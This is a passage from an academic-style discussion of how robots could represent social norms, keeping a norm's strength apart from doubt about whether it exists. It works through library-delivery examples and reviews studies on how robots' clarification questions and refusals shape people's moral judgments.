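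A robot that learned from such a survey would still have to interpret the answers. A librarian who rates "Robots should be quiet" at 5 out of 10 may consider it a mild norm or may not have made up their mind. The group's average is also ambiguous, since it is 5 if everyone answers 5 or if half the staff answer 0 and half answer 10.

### Sharp but weak, vague but strict

The main objection to using one fuzzy degree for both vagueness and strength is that they vary independently. At some formal dinners, guests are supposed to pass the port to the left. This norm is sharp, because left and right have no borderline cases here, but it is weak, because few people would be upset if the bottle went the wrong way. Parents must not leave a young child alone near deep water. "Young", "near" and "deep" are all vague, yet people demand strict compliance. If a robot stored 0.3 both for passing the port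 correctly and for a borderline case of leaving a child near water, it could not distinguish a trivial breach of etiquette from a possibly serious failure of care.

Defenders of degrees of truth can reply that their logics can represent both. Fermüller allows the statement inside an obligation to be graded as well as the obligation itself, so "You should keep your distance" could have one degree for how well the distance has been kept and another for how much it ought to be kept. This answers the objection, but it requires two numbers instead of one.

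In a third library case, C, the robot is certain of a strict ban on loud noise with a penalty of 10, and its announcement would be loud to degree 0.4. Multiplying gives an expected penalty of 4, as in cases A and B. This figure is right if people's annoyance grows steadily with loudness. If each person instead tolerates noise up to some point and then takes full offense, the penalty depends on who is in the room, and a membership function does not contain that information. The robot could reduce the violation in case C by lowering its voice, but that would not help where a mild norm forbids all speech.

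## The view that strength and uncertainty need separate quantities

A designer who uses probabilities or fuzzy degrees can represent both a doubtful norm and a mild one by adding a second number. Some philosophers and designers start with two numbers because they think how sure one is of a norm and how much the norm matters are different quantities. On their view, a robot should store both and combine them only when it acts.

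### Certitude, importance and robustness

The philosophical case comes from a debate about how people judge what is good or right. Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004, first published in 2002) distinguishes three ways in which these judgments vary. Certitude is how confident a person is in a judgment. Importance is how good or bad the person takes something to be compared with other things. Robustness is how well the person's confidence would hold up against new information.

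Smith uses the distinction to attack non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express desires or similar attitudes rather than beliefs. Ridge (2003) explains the argument in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*. A desire has a strength, which can change as the person learns more. These changes can represent robustness, but that leaves only the strength to represent both certitude and importance, which are distinct. A robot that stores a single weight for each norm has the same problem.

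Non-cognitivists have replied by accepting the distinction and adding structure to their accounts. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, suggests that a moral judgment involves a belief about what an improved version of oneself would want. Certitude is one's confidence in this belief, and importance is how strongly the improved self would want the thing. For example, Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether it would recommend marriage. Ridge gives a similar account in terms of an ideal adviser. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, also argues that some versions of non-cognitivism can represent both quantities. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* looks for the missing structure in Spinoza's idea of vacillation, in which someone loves and hates the same thing.

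Lenman's account also includes how much a person cares about doing what their improved self would want. People can be sure that something is very important and still neglect it. The cost in Oldenburg and Tan's formula likewise measures an agent's motivation, not the community's demand.

The robot also has to combine the two numbers well. Smith considers the idea that valuing something means desiring to desire it, with one desire's strength representing certitude and the other's representing importance. One of his objections is that the stronger second-order desire would then always win. But great confidence about a small matter sometimes outweighs faint confidence about a large one, and sometimes the reverse. Ridge describes someone who thinks pleasure is better than knowledge but is much less sure that pleasure is good at all. If they are unsure enough, it may make sense for them to choose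 knowledge.

Suppose a robot must break one of two norms. The first has probability 0.9 and a penalty of 2, so its expected penalty is 1.8. The second has probability 0.1. If its penalty is 10, its expected penalty is 1 and the robot should break it. If its penalty is 30, its expected penalty is 3 and the robot should break the first norm instead. A robot that compared probabilities first and used strengths only to break ties would break the second norm in both cases.

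Multiplying the two numbers produces the right trade-off, so defenders of a single combined weight can accept everything Smith observes about motivation. The argument shows that a judgment has two dimensions, but not that a robot needs more than their product when it chooses.

For a robot, certitude corresponds to the probability that a norm exists, and importance to the norm's strength. Robustness roughly corresponds to the width of a belief interval. Suppose a robot estimates the chance that a new library bans noise from the share of earlier libraries that did. The estimate is 0.4 whether 2 of 5 libraries had a ban or 400 of 1,000 did. Finding one more library with a ban raises the estimate to 0.5 in the first case but leaves it at about 0.4 in the second.

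The match is only rough because a narrow interval can still be fragile, as it was in the example about eating on a bus.

### A scale from forbidden to obligatory

Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), where D relates an action A to a context C. In most deontic logics, D only names the category. Malle and colleagues instead give D a value from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (obligatory). Whether the value is above or below 0.5 determines the category, and its distance from 0.5 determines the strength. A value of 0.05 is close to the strictest possible ban, while 0.45 is mild discouragement.

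This scale lets a robot represent differences in strength that a yes-or-no norm leaves out. The robot can place "required" closer to 1 than "suggested", whereas Olson and Forbus's system treats "must" and "should" alike. A planner can also use the values. Malle and colleagues propose that obligations create goals, with higher priority for stronger obligations, and that prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal that would require something forbidden. The scale cannot represent grades of permission, even though the people Malle and colleagues asked also agreed on how to order words for permission.

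Their proposal separately represents doubt about whether a norm applies. The robot uses features of its surroundings, such as the furniture, the time of day and the roles of the people present, to estimate how likely it is to be in a given context.

The interval that stands for prevalence is harder to defend. Elsewhere in the same paper, Malle and colleagues treat prevalence and demand as separate parameters and write that neither reduces to the other.

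The center of the interval can describe a norm that nobody holds. Suppose half of a community thinks that guests must finish everything on their plate, and the other half thinks that they must not. The answers are 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5, and the robot concludes that finishing is optional. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from 0.40 to 0.60 after 100 people, and from 0.49 to 0.51 after 10,000. The robot would then be almost certain that guests may do as they like, even though either choice offends half the community. To notice the split, it has to store the spread of the individual answers, which does not shrink as it asks more people.

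The width of the interval is also ambiguous. Suppose a robot stores a value of 0.2 with an interval from 0 to 0.4. It may have asked very few people, or it may know exactly what people demand and that many of them ignore the norm.

Cases A and B show both problems together. If the strictest ban has a penalty of 10 and penalties grow in proportion to strength, the certain mild norm in case B, with a penalty of 4, has a value of 0.3, which is 0.4 of the way from 0.5 to 0. In case A, the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3.

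If the width represents the robot's doubt, case A gets an interval of 0 to 0.5 and case B gets 0.3 to 0.3. If it represents prevalence, the intervals are the same, because people in both cases follow whatever norm they have. Even when the width represents doubt, the interval for case A is misleading, because it includes the mild ban at 0.3, which the robot has ruled out.

### Importance and probability in logic

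Dellunde and Godo, who leave the norms themselves yes-or-no, write N(Oq) for the importance of the obligation to be quiet and P(Oq) for its probability. Oq is true or false in each possible world, and both operators measure the set of worlds in which it is true. N uses a necessity measure, which obeys

μ(X and Y) = min(μ(X), μ(Y)),

and P uses a probability measure, which obeys

μ(X or Y) = μ(X) + μ(Y), if X and Y cannot both be true.

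Under the axioms, the importance of two norms taken together is the lower of their separate importances. The probability that at least one of two norms holds is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both hold. The importance and probability operators both give 0 to a contradiction and 1 to anything that ordinary deontic logic can prove.

Their example of the company discount shows how N settles a conflict. Suppose the norm that premium customers get a discount has importance 0.4, and the norm that special orders get none has importance 0.7. John is a premium customer who places a special order. The two norms then imply a contradiction, which has the lower degree, 0.4, because it depends on both. The company then accepts only conclusions with a degree above 0.4. The ban on the discount has a degree of 0.7, so John pays the full price.

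Only the order of the importances matters here. Degrees of 0.1 and 0.9 would have led to the same decision, so a robot could not multiply N by a probability to get a meaningful expected loss. Necessity measures come from the study of uncertainty, and N behaves partly like confidence. An obligation and its opposite cannot both have a positive degree in a model of this logic, because their conjunction is a contradiction and must get 0. That makes sense for confidence, but two clashing norms can both be important. Dellunde and Godo therefore must add a step that discards conclusions below a certain degree.

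The two operators belong to separate logics, which Dellunde and Godo never combine. The logic for N uses the minimum rule for "and", while the logic for P uses Łukasiewicz's rules, which can express addition. A designer could put both measures in one model, so that a robot could record an obligation as unimportant but nearly certain. The designer would then have to decide how the robot should combine importance and probability when it acts. To calculate expected losses, they would also need a scale of importance on which the distances between values are meaningful.

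### Agents that keep importance and doubt apart

Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, present an architecture for agents with graded beliefs, desires and intentions. Their example is a simulated firefighter whose one norm is to abandon a rescue that becomes too risky. Three experts give the firefighter salience ratings of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8 for the norm. The firefighter combines these into a salience of 0.64, giving less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others.

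The firefighter stores its beliefs about the situation separately. It is certain that it is acting as a firefighter, and it gives 0.5 to the rescue being risky. It then multiplies the three numbers to find how relevant the norm is:

relevance = 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.

A norm that certainly applied and had a salience of 0.32 would have the same relevance. But the firefighter keeps the 0.64 and the 0.5 separately, so it can recalculate the relevance when the fire spreads. Criado and colleagues justify the multiplication by noting that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their probabilities. This is a poor reason, because salience is not a probability. A better one is that the product resembles an expected cost.

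The stored numbers do not quite match the distinction between strength and doubt. Criado and colleagues adopt a definition of salience that covers both how active a norm is in a group and how important it is, which mixes prevalence with strength. The number for risk is also ambiguous. In the simulation, the firefighter sees exactly which neighboring squares are on fire and uses the fraction that are burning as its certainty that the rescue is risky. If half are burning, the firefighter has no doubt about the fire, and the 0.5 measures how well the vague word "risky" fits.

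The architecture does not keep a number for doubt about whether the norm exists. The firefighter checks whether an expert's message is trustworthy enough and, if it is, ignores any remaining doubt about the message. *Normative Deliberation in Graded BDI Agents*, by Criado, Argente and Botti, describes an earlier version of the architecture that gives each recognized norm a degree of certainty instead of the salience used in the later version.

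In the simulations, a firefighter that ignored the norm saved nearly everyone who could be saved but survived only 22% of its rescues. One that left whenever more than 31% of the neighboring squares were burning saved 81% and survived 79% of the time. One that used the new architecture, with its own life and the victims' lives weighted equally, saved 88% and survived 77% of the time.

These results do not show that storing salience separately helps. Salience stayed at 0.64 throughout, and the firefighter decided whether to obey by comparing the likely consequences of obeying and disobeying. Salience affected only the strength of the resulting desire.

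Engesser and Ciabattoni separate weights from beliefs more cleanly. Each norm has a whole-number weight, and the agent has beliefs about the facts and about which norms exist. Their logic is "doxastic", meaning it can express statements about belief. It distinguishes an agent that believes a cyclist is present from one that merely cannot rule this out. But it has no probabilities, so an agent can only believe a claim, believe its opposite or leave the question open.

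The logic can represent cases A and B if the benefit of announcing the parcel is written as a norm of weight 5 that requires announcing it. In case A, the robot leaves open whether there is a ban of weight 10. Speaking could violate this ban, while silence certainly violates the norm of weight 5, so a robot that assumes the worst stays silent. In case B, speaking violates a norm of weight 4 and silence violates one of weight 5, so the robot speaks. The robot no longer confuses the cases, but in case A it would stay silent even if the chance of a strict ban were one in a million.

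A designer can also write the agent's doubt into the norms. In a second version of the self-driving car example, one norm requires the car to move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. Another forbids moving right if the car cannot rule out a cyclist. These norms never conflict, so the designer can give both a weight of 1 instead of ranking them. The car can settle both conditions by checking its own beliefs. But the designer must decide in advance how much doubt is acceptable, and "cannot rule out" covers a 1% chance of a cyclist as well as a 90% chance.

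### A general form

The schemes differ in which quantities they keep apart.

| Scheme | Strength | Doubt that the norm exists | Doubt that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues | Distance from 0.5 on the scale | No separate number | Likelihood of the context |
| Dellunde and Godo | N, which only ranks norms | P, in a separate logic | No separate number |
| Criado and colleagues | Salience | A threshold for trusting messages | Certainty about the situation and the agent's role |
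| Engesser and Ciabattoni | A whole-number weight | Believed, disbelieved or open | Believed, disbelieved or open |

A more general form consists of the probability p that the community has the norm and a probability distribution over the norm's strength s if it does. The probability that there is no norm is 1 − p. Meteorologists can describe tomorrow's rain in the same way, with a chance that it stays dry and a distribution over the amount of rain if it doesn't. If strength is on the same scale as the penalties, the robot can calculate

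expected cost of a violation = p × (average of s if the norm exists).

If the robot is also unsure whether the norm covers the present situation, it multiplies the result by the probability that the norm does. This assumes that the norm is equally likely to cover the situation whether it is strict or mild.

| Situation | Probability of a norm | Strength if there is one | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
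| Case A | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Case B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A certain norm of unknown strength | 1 | 2 or 6, equally likely | 4 |
| The library with ten visitors | 0.7 | 4 with probability 0.96, 10 with probability 0.04 | 3 |

The third situation shows that a robot can be unsure of a norm's strength without doubting that the norm exists. A single probability for a yes-or-no norm cannot represent this kind of doubt. The last row restates what the robot with three hypotheses learned from watching ten library visitors. When that robot added a weak norm to its hypotheses, it began using the general form with two grades of strength.

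The parts can also change separately. If a librarian confirms that there is a rule about noise without saying how strict it is, p rises to 1 and the distribution over strength can stay the same. The expected cost rises from 4 to 10 in case A and stays at 4 in case B.

The form does not cover a robot that is unsure whether an action is forbidden or obligatory. That robot needs a probability and a distribution over strength for each possibility. The form also does not represent robustness, which requires some record of how much evidence the robot has, such as the number of libraries it has visited.

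When a community is divided over a norm, the robot should store each group's norm separately, along with the size of the group. In the example about finishing one's plate, the robot may be certain about what people think, so giving each norm a probability of 0.5 would misrepresent its knowledge. Vagueness also needs its own number, since neither p nor s measures how well "too close" describes a distance of ninety centimeters.

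### Whether "no norm" is only a strength of zero

A critic could object that the probability p is unnecessary. If a community has no norm against noise, nobody demands silence, so the strength of the norm is zero. The robot could then store a single distribution over strengths from zero upward. Criado and colleagues do something similar, since an expert who believes a norm no longer exists reports a salience of 0.

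The critic is right mathematically. In case A, the distribution would assign a probability of 0.6 to zero and 0.4 to 10. This contains the same information as the general form, and the expected cost is still 4.

Cases A and B both have an average strength of 4, so a designer who summarizes the distribution by its average cannot distinguish them. Adding the standard deviation, which is about 4.9 for case A and 0 for case B, distinguishes them but can still mislead. If the robot assumed a bell curve with that average and standard deviation for case A, it would give about a fifth of the probability to strengths below zero. It would also treat a strength near 4 as the most likely, although it knows that the norm is either strict or absent. A single distribution works only if the robot represents the probability that the strength is exactly zero, 1 − p, separately from the rest.

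Combining reports from several people raises a similar problem. In the firefighting example, salience ratings of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8 give a combined salience of 0.64. If the second expert instead reports that the norm no longer exists, which counts as a rating of 0, the formula that Criado and colleagues use gives 0.65. The combined salience rises slightly because the expert's rating differs more from the others and so receives less weight.

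Discounting an unusual rating may be sensible if all three experts are judging the strength of an existing norm. But the second expert could be the only one who has heard about a change in the rules. With separate quantities, the robot could, for example, give the norm a probability of two thirds and average only the ratings from the two experts who assume it exists. The strength would be about 0.78 if the norm still exists. If the robot confirmed that the second expert was right, it could set the probability to 0 without first deciding how to average the ratings.

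The boundary between a very weak norm and no norm remains arbitrary. This matters little for the robot's choices, because a norm with almost no penalty barely changes the expected value of its actions. The boundary could matter more when a community is changing and people still strictly demand compliance after many have stopped complying. At some point, too few people follow the norm for it to count as one, but a violation would still upset people. A robot designed to avoid upsetting people should then act on the remaining demand, even if its designer no longer calls it a norm.

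### Whether the extra numbers are worth their cost

Another objection is that the benefit of separate quantities doesn't justify the work of adding them, because a designer has to set each additional number or the robot has to learn it. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer considered 68 candidate norms. One combined weight for each norm would require 68 numbers. A probability and an average strength for each would require 136, and adding a measure of how uncertain the strength is would bring the total to 204. Malle and colleagues expect that designers will have to supply at least the starting values for prevalence, because observation alone will rarely be enough.

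A computer can easily store and multiply a few hundred numbers, but finding good values for them is hard. If a robot has heard only one vague remark about a norm, a detailed distribution over the norm's strength would mostly reflect the designer's guesses. If those guesses are poor, the robot could make worse decisions than one with a single well-chosen weight. It is also unclear whether people's words and behavior give a robot enough evidence to estimate both quantities.

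Designers can reduce the number of quantities by letting norms share strengths. They could sort the 68 candidates into three classes, such as minor etiquette, serious disturbance and danger to people. The robot would then need 68 probabilities and three strengths, or 71 numbers in all. It would lose the differences in strength within each class, but it could still distinguish a safety norm it is unsure of from an etiquette norm it is sure of. The classes would also help the robot estimate the strength of a norm it has just heard of, since a rule about noise is unlikely to be as strict as one about injuring people.

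The benefit of separate quantities depends on how the robot will use its norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum robot has a short, fixed list of norms that its designers chose, so it has nothing to learn about them and one weight for each is enough. A delivery robot that enters unfamiliar libraries will keep hearing that a rule does or doesn't exist, often from people who don't say how strict it is. With only a combined weight, it could not tell how much to change that weight after such a remark.

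## How confusing doubt with weakness changes a robot's behavior

A robot that acts once, without a chance to learn first, can treat a doubtful strict norm the same as a certain mild one. The delivery robot is rarely in that position, because it can ask a librarian, returns to the same library, and hears people comment on the rules. It also sometimes has to break one norm to keep another, or answer a visitor who asks what the rules are. For most of these situations, the evidence that the confusion matters comes from calculations, and researchers have run studies with human participants only on what robots say.

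### Asking before acting

Suppose the robot can ask a librarian, who always knows, whether the library bans noise. Asking takes up everyone's time, which lowers the robot's gain by 0.5. In case A, the librarian says there is no ban with probability 0.6, and the robot then speaks and gains 5. Otherwise it stays silent and gains nothing. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.5, compared with 1 for speaking without asking. In case B, the robot already knows the answer and would speak anyway, so asking lowers its gain from 1 to 0.5.

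| Policy | Case A | Case B | Average if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always ask | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask only in case A | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 |

A robot that stores only the combined weight of 4 cannot follow the last policy, because it cannot tell which case it is in.

If the robot would speak without asking but would stay silent under a ban, the answer is worth

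p(c − b) = 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2,

which is the probability of a ban multiplied by the loss that the robot avoids by knowing about it. If c is smaller than b, the answer is worth nothing, since the robot would speak even if the norm existed. Doubt alone is therefore no reason to ask. A robot that gives probability 0.4 to a mild norm with a penalty of 4 should just speak.

Even if the librarian's answer is right only 90% of the time, asking in case A has a net expected value of 2.

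The question the robot should ask also depends on what it doubts. Suppose it is certain that there is a norm against noise but thinks penalties of 2 and 6 are equally likely. Asking whether there is a rule about noise would waste time. If it asked how much people mind, it could speak under the weaker norm, for a gain of 3, and stay silent under the stronger one. That raises its expected gain from 1 to 1.5, so the question is just worth asking. The combined weight is 4 here too, so the robot can't use it to choose which question to ask.

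### Returning to the same library

Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries to one library and announces itself every time. The penalties total 80 for certain in case B, and either 0 or 200 in case A. The expected total is 80 in both cases, so with benefits of 100, the expected net gain is 20.

The extremes in case A arise because all 20 announcements depend on a single fact. If the robot went to 20 different libraries, each with its own 0.4 chance of a strict ban, the total would fall between 60 and 100 about three times in four. A robot that stored 4 for each announcement could not tell that its mistakes could all affect the same people.

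One answer also covers all 20 deliveries. Asking once in case A raises the expected total gain from 20 to 0.6 × 100 − 0.5 = 59.5. In case B, it lowers the gain from 20 to 19.5. The robot could also speak once and watch how people react. If a strict ban always provoked an unmistakable reaction, the expected total gain from this approach in case A would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (5 − 10) = 58. Asking is slightly better, and it doesn't disturb anyone's reading.

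The chance to learn can change what the robot should do on its first visit. If an announcement is worth only 3 units, a robot making only one delivery should stay silent in both cases, because the expected penalty is 4. With 20 deliveries ahead, it should still stay silent in case B, but in case A speaking once to find out would bring an expected gain of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (3 − 10) = 33.2, and asking first would bring 35.5. A robot with only the combined weight would stay silent on all 20 visits in case A, although the library probably has no rule.

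### When people confirm a norm

Confirmation should change the robot's confidence that a norm exists, but it should not make the norm stricter. Suppose a robot in case B stores the single number 0.4, meaning that the penalty is 0.4 of the strictest one, which is 10. Ten visitors then tell it that noise is slightly frowned upon. The robot counts each remark as a yes and updates its number with a running average:

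new number = 0.9 × old number + 0.1 × 1.

The number is 0.46 after one visitor and 0.51 after two. The robot falls silent after the second visitor, when the supposed penalty exceeds the benefit of 5, even though everyone it met agreed that the norm was mild. After ten visitors the number is 0.79, and the robot acts as if the penalty were 7.9.

In case A, the same update would be roughly right, because the expected penalty should rise from 4 to nearly 10 if ten people confirm that the library has a strict ban. A designer could prevent the mistake in case B by leaving the number unchanged after confirmations, but then a robot in case A would keep speaking after ten people had told it about the ban, and would lose 5 units on every delivery. The robot that wrongly falls silent in case B forgoes only 1 unit per delivery.

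In the running average used by Sarathy and colleagues, agreement alone can raise the center of the interval. For listening in the library, which 96% of respondents permitted, the center rose from 0.5 to about 0.8, although no respondent had said how important it was that people be free to listen. A designer who used that center to measure the norm's strength would make the same mistake as the robot in case B.

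### Breaking one norm to keep another

Sometimes every option may violate a norm. Suppose the robot has to take a parcel to the back office. It can go through the reading room, where its motor noise will certainly violate a mild norm with a penalty of 4. Or it can use a staff corridor, where noise is not a problem but robots may be strictly forbidden. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to this ban existing and a penalty of 10 to breaking it.

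A robot that is indifferent to risk compares expected penalties and takes the corridor. A cautious robot may choose differently. It could square each penalty before averaging, so that large penalties count for more. A more extreme method is to compare only the worst possible results, as Engesser and Ciabattoni's self-driving car does.

| What the robot compares | Reading room | Corridor | Choice | Takes the corridor if the probability of a ban is |
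|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 4 | 3 | Corridor | below 0.4 |
| Expected squared penalty | 16 | 30 | Reading room | below 0.16 |
| Worst possible penalty | 4 | 10 | Reading room | zero |

A designer who stored only the combined weights, 4 and 3, could not make the robot cautious later. The designer could not recover the 30 and the 10 from the 3, which could also represent a norm known with certainty that has a penalty of 3. If it did, even the most cautious robot should take the corridor.

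Caution also affects whether the robot asks about the ban. Suppose calling the staff adds a loss of 0.5 units. The robot that compares expected penalties should call, because its expected loss falls from 3 to 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 = 1.7. The robot that squares penalties should call too. The robot that looks only at the worst case should not, because if the staff confirm the ban, it still has to use the reading room, and its total loss is 4.5 instead of 4. A designer who wants a careful robot probably wants one that asks, so planning for the worst case is a poor way to get it.

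### What people conclude from a robot's question

A robot also has to talk about norms. If a visitor wants to take a phone call, an honest robot would say "I am not sure this is allowed" in case A and "This is slightly frowned upon" in case B. Suppose the call is worth 6 units to her. In case B, she would hear that the call is slightly frowned upon and take it. If she heard the same sentence in case A, she would also take the call, and might violate a strict ban that she could have asked about. If she heard "I am not sure" in case B, she would ask someone else a question that the robot could have answered.

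English makes this harder, since "I'm not sure that's allowed" is also a polite way to say no.

Several experiments show that people draw conclusions about norms from a robot's words even when the robot is only asking for details. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) explains why robots ask so readily. If someone wants "the cup" and there are two cups, asking which one is usually much easier than undoing a wrong action. For efficiency, many systems ask as soon as they detect the ambiguity, before they check whether the action is permissible. A robot told to punch Sean might therefore ask "Sean McColl or Sean Bailey?", even if it would never punch anyone. Since people normally ask only for information they need, the question suggests that the robot is willing to punch one of them.

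In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) tested how such a question affected 47 people. Participants read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Then they imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask which one. Their average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83.

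This first study had no control group, so the rise could have come from answering the same question twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, added a control group. Some participants imagined the command to destroy a computer, and others imagined a command to inspect it. In both cases the robot asked which computer. The 2019 experiment replaced the text with short videos of a person talking to Pepper, and the objectionable command became "knock over the computer". Ratings rose about one standard deviation more after this command than after "inspect" (95% interval 0.49 to 1.60).

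In these two experiments, both the person's command and the robot's question differed between the groups. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the command alone could have made the act seem more acceptable. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes their next experiment, which kept the command the same. A man alone in an office asks Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper either asks which of two cash boxes he means or refuses. Participants who saw it ask considered the theft more permissible than those who saw it refuse.

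The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the effect exists than if it does not.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Comparison | Bayes factor for a change in people's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2018 | 47 | Before and after the question | 1,069 |
| Text with a control group, 2018 | 60 | "Destroy" or "inspect" | 107 |
| Video, 2019 | 58 | "Knock over" or "inspect" | 310 |
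| Video, 2020 | 80 | Question or refusal | 19 |

The 2019 experiment also replicated an effect from an earlier text study. When Jackson and Williams took that effect as their starting assumption, the video data gave a Bayes factor of about 2,100 in its favor.

The evidence for a difference is therefore strong, though all four experiments come from one laboratory and measure what people say within minutes of reading or watching. The 2020 experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the others because participants did not rate the theft beforehand. The question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it.

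The reason for the change is less clear. Someone whose rating moves from 2 to 4 may now think that knocking over a computer is less bad, or may still think it is just as bad to damage important equipment but doubt that these computers are important. Jackson and Williams raise the second possibility, and add that people might assume the robot's maker had a good reason to let it knock over computers. A single scale from impermissible to permissible cannot separate a weaker norm from doubt about whether it applies. In the first study, the standard deviation of the ratings also grew from 1.85 to 2.38, so people disagreed more after the question than before it. The remedy depends on the explanation. The robot could stress how serious the damage would be if the norm has weakened, or mention that an experiment is running on one of the computers if people doubt that the norm applies.

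Pepper's questions took the action for granted and were only about its object. The experiments did not include a question like "May I speak aloud here?", which is about the norm itself and suggests that the robot would accept a no. The results therefore do not show that the delivery robot should avoid asking in case A.

### Refusing a command

The 2020 paper also presents an algorithm that checks what is permissible before the robot asks for clarification. The robot lists the possible meanings of a command and simulates each in a copy of its model of the world. It discards any that would require a forbidden action or state, or that it cannot carry out. If several meanings remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it states its assumption and acts, and if none remains, it explains why it cannot comply. For example, if the robot is told to get "the vase" and one vase is plastic while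 the other is too fragile for it to handle, it says that it assumes the plastic one is meant and fetches it.

The algorithm treats every action as either forbidden or not, so it has no suitable reply for either library case. If the designer lists noise as forbidden, the robot will refuse to announce itself in case B, where people would only mind a little, and in case A it will cite a ban that probably does not exist. If the designer leaves noise off the list, the robot will not mention the norm. The opening of Pepper's refusal, "I believe that I cannot steal the green cash box", adds to the confusion because it sounds slightly unsure, although the robot stored the ban on stealing without doubt. Jackson and Williams suggest that the phrasing may need to depend on how forbidden an action is.

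In the doctoral thesis *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) argues from further experiments that the politeness of a refusal should match the severity of the violation. Two 2025 studies examine refusals more closely.

In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated an earlier laboratory experiment online with 200 people. Participants watched a person make improper requests to a robot while a teammate was out of the room, and rated the wrongness of each request from 1 to 7. Tampering with the teammate's payment code scored 6.52, cheating on the task 5.18, bullying 5.16 and a playful prank 3.57. The robot replied bluntly, in a formal and apologetic tone, in a chummy tone, or with vague hints.

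Participants rated the blunt and formal replies as more likely to be effective (5.17 and 5.13 out of 7) than the chummy replies (4.63) and the hints (4.05). One participant complained that a teammate could not tell from such a reply whether the answer was yes or no, so indirect wording can make a firm refusal sound like doubt.

The study gives mixed support to the idea that replies should fit the violation. Participants found the replies to the prank about right on average, but the replies to the payment tampering too polite. This suggests that a robot needs information about how serious a violation is. But no style of reply suited severe violations in particular, and the data favored no such pattern by about 20 to 1. Mott and colleagues suggest that their four violations may have covered too small a range. In written comments, participants wanted to know how the robot's reasoning adapts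 to severity and whether the person had made such requests before.

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked what reasons a robot should give for refusing a command that is both wrong and hard to carry out. In their videos, someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each of 97 people saw three of these commands and chose one of four refusals for each. Of the 291 choices, 258 included the moral reason, and about half of those also mentioned the robot's limited ability. The severity of the violation did not affect which reasons people wanted.

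The wording of the moral reason varied with severity, from "kind of wrong" for the empty cup to "really wrong" for the coffee. Participants never saw wording that didn't match the severity, so the study does not test whether matching them helps. The refusals are still a useful model for the library. They expressed severity in words and the robot's chance of failing as a percentage, and participants chose a reply with both nearly half the time. A robot could report a doubtful strict norm in the same way, by saying "There may be a rule against this, and if there is, it's a strict one."

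The robots in these experiments were always certain that the request was wrong, so the argument for saying "I am not sure this is allowed" still rests on reasoning about what listeners need to know.

### Learning severity from yes-or-no answers

A robot that adjusts its replies to the severity of a violation has to get the severity from somewhere. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a simple model, which they call naive, for choosing a reply to a violation. A reply is useful if it corrects people's beliefs about how bad the violation was:

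moral utility = Σ (|S − Sᵢ| − |S − R|),

where the sum covers everyone present. S is the actual severity, Sᵢ is the severity that person i believes it has, and R is the severity that the reply conveys. From this, the robot subtracts the embarrassment that the reply causes the violator, which counts for more in front of people whose opinion matters to them.

Suppose one visitor is talking in the library and thinks nobody minds, so Sᵢ is 0. If the actual severity is 0.3 and the robot conveys 0.3, the moral utility is 0.3. If it conveys 0.58, the utility falls to 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02. After subtracting the embarrassment, the robot would probably have done better to say nothing.

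Wen and Williams write that a robot could learn the actual severity from human data, and they cite an earlier study by Sarathy and colleagues and another by Wen and colleagues. Neither measured severity. The first recorded only whether people thought an action was permitted, and the second dealt with the meanings of polite requests, which don't violate any norm.

If the robot set severity by the share of people who said an action was not permitted, talking in a library would have a severity of 0.58 and walking in a boardroom 0.68. Strangely, the robot would then scold someone more harshly for walking around a boardroom than for talking in a library.

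Wen and Williams also mention other sources, such as telling the robot how severe a violation is or calculating the harm, so their model does not depend on these surveys. Surveys could also have people rate how wrong an action is. The 1-to-7 ratings of wrongness in the two 2025 studies distinguish a prank from tampering with someone's pay, whereas people asked whether each is permitted might say no to both. Even these ratings may reflect some doubt, because the teammate might have enjoyed the prank. A middling score could mean that people thought the prank was mildly wrong or that they could not tell whether it was wrong.

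The model would also need a way to express uncertainty. In case A, the severity of an announcement is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, if 1 stands for the strictest ban. If the robot conveys a severity of R, the expected error is

0.4 × (1 − R) + 0.6 × R = 0.4 + 0.2R.

This is smallest when R is 0, so the best single severity to convey in case A is 0. In case B, the best severity is 0.4. Telling people in case A that noise is slightly frowned upon would be worse than not mentioning a norm, because the statement would be wrong under every possibility. But saying nothing would leave them unaware of a possible strict ban, and the model has no option for "I am not sure".

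### When the stakes are small

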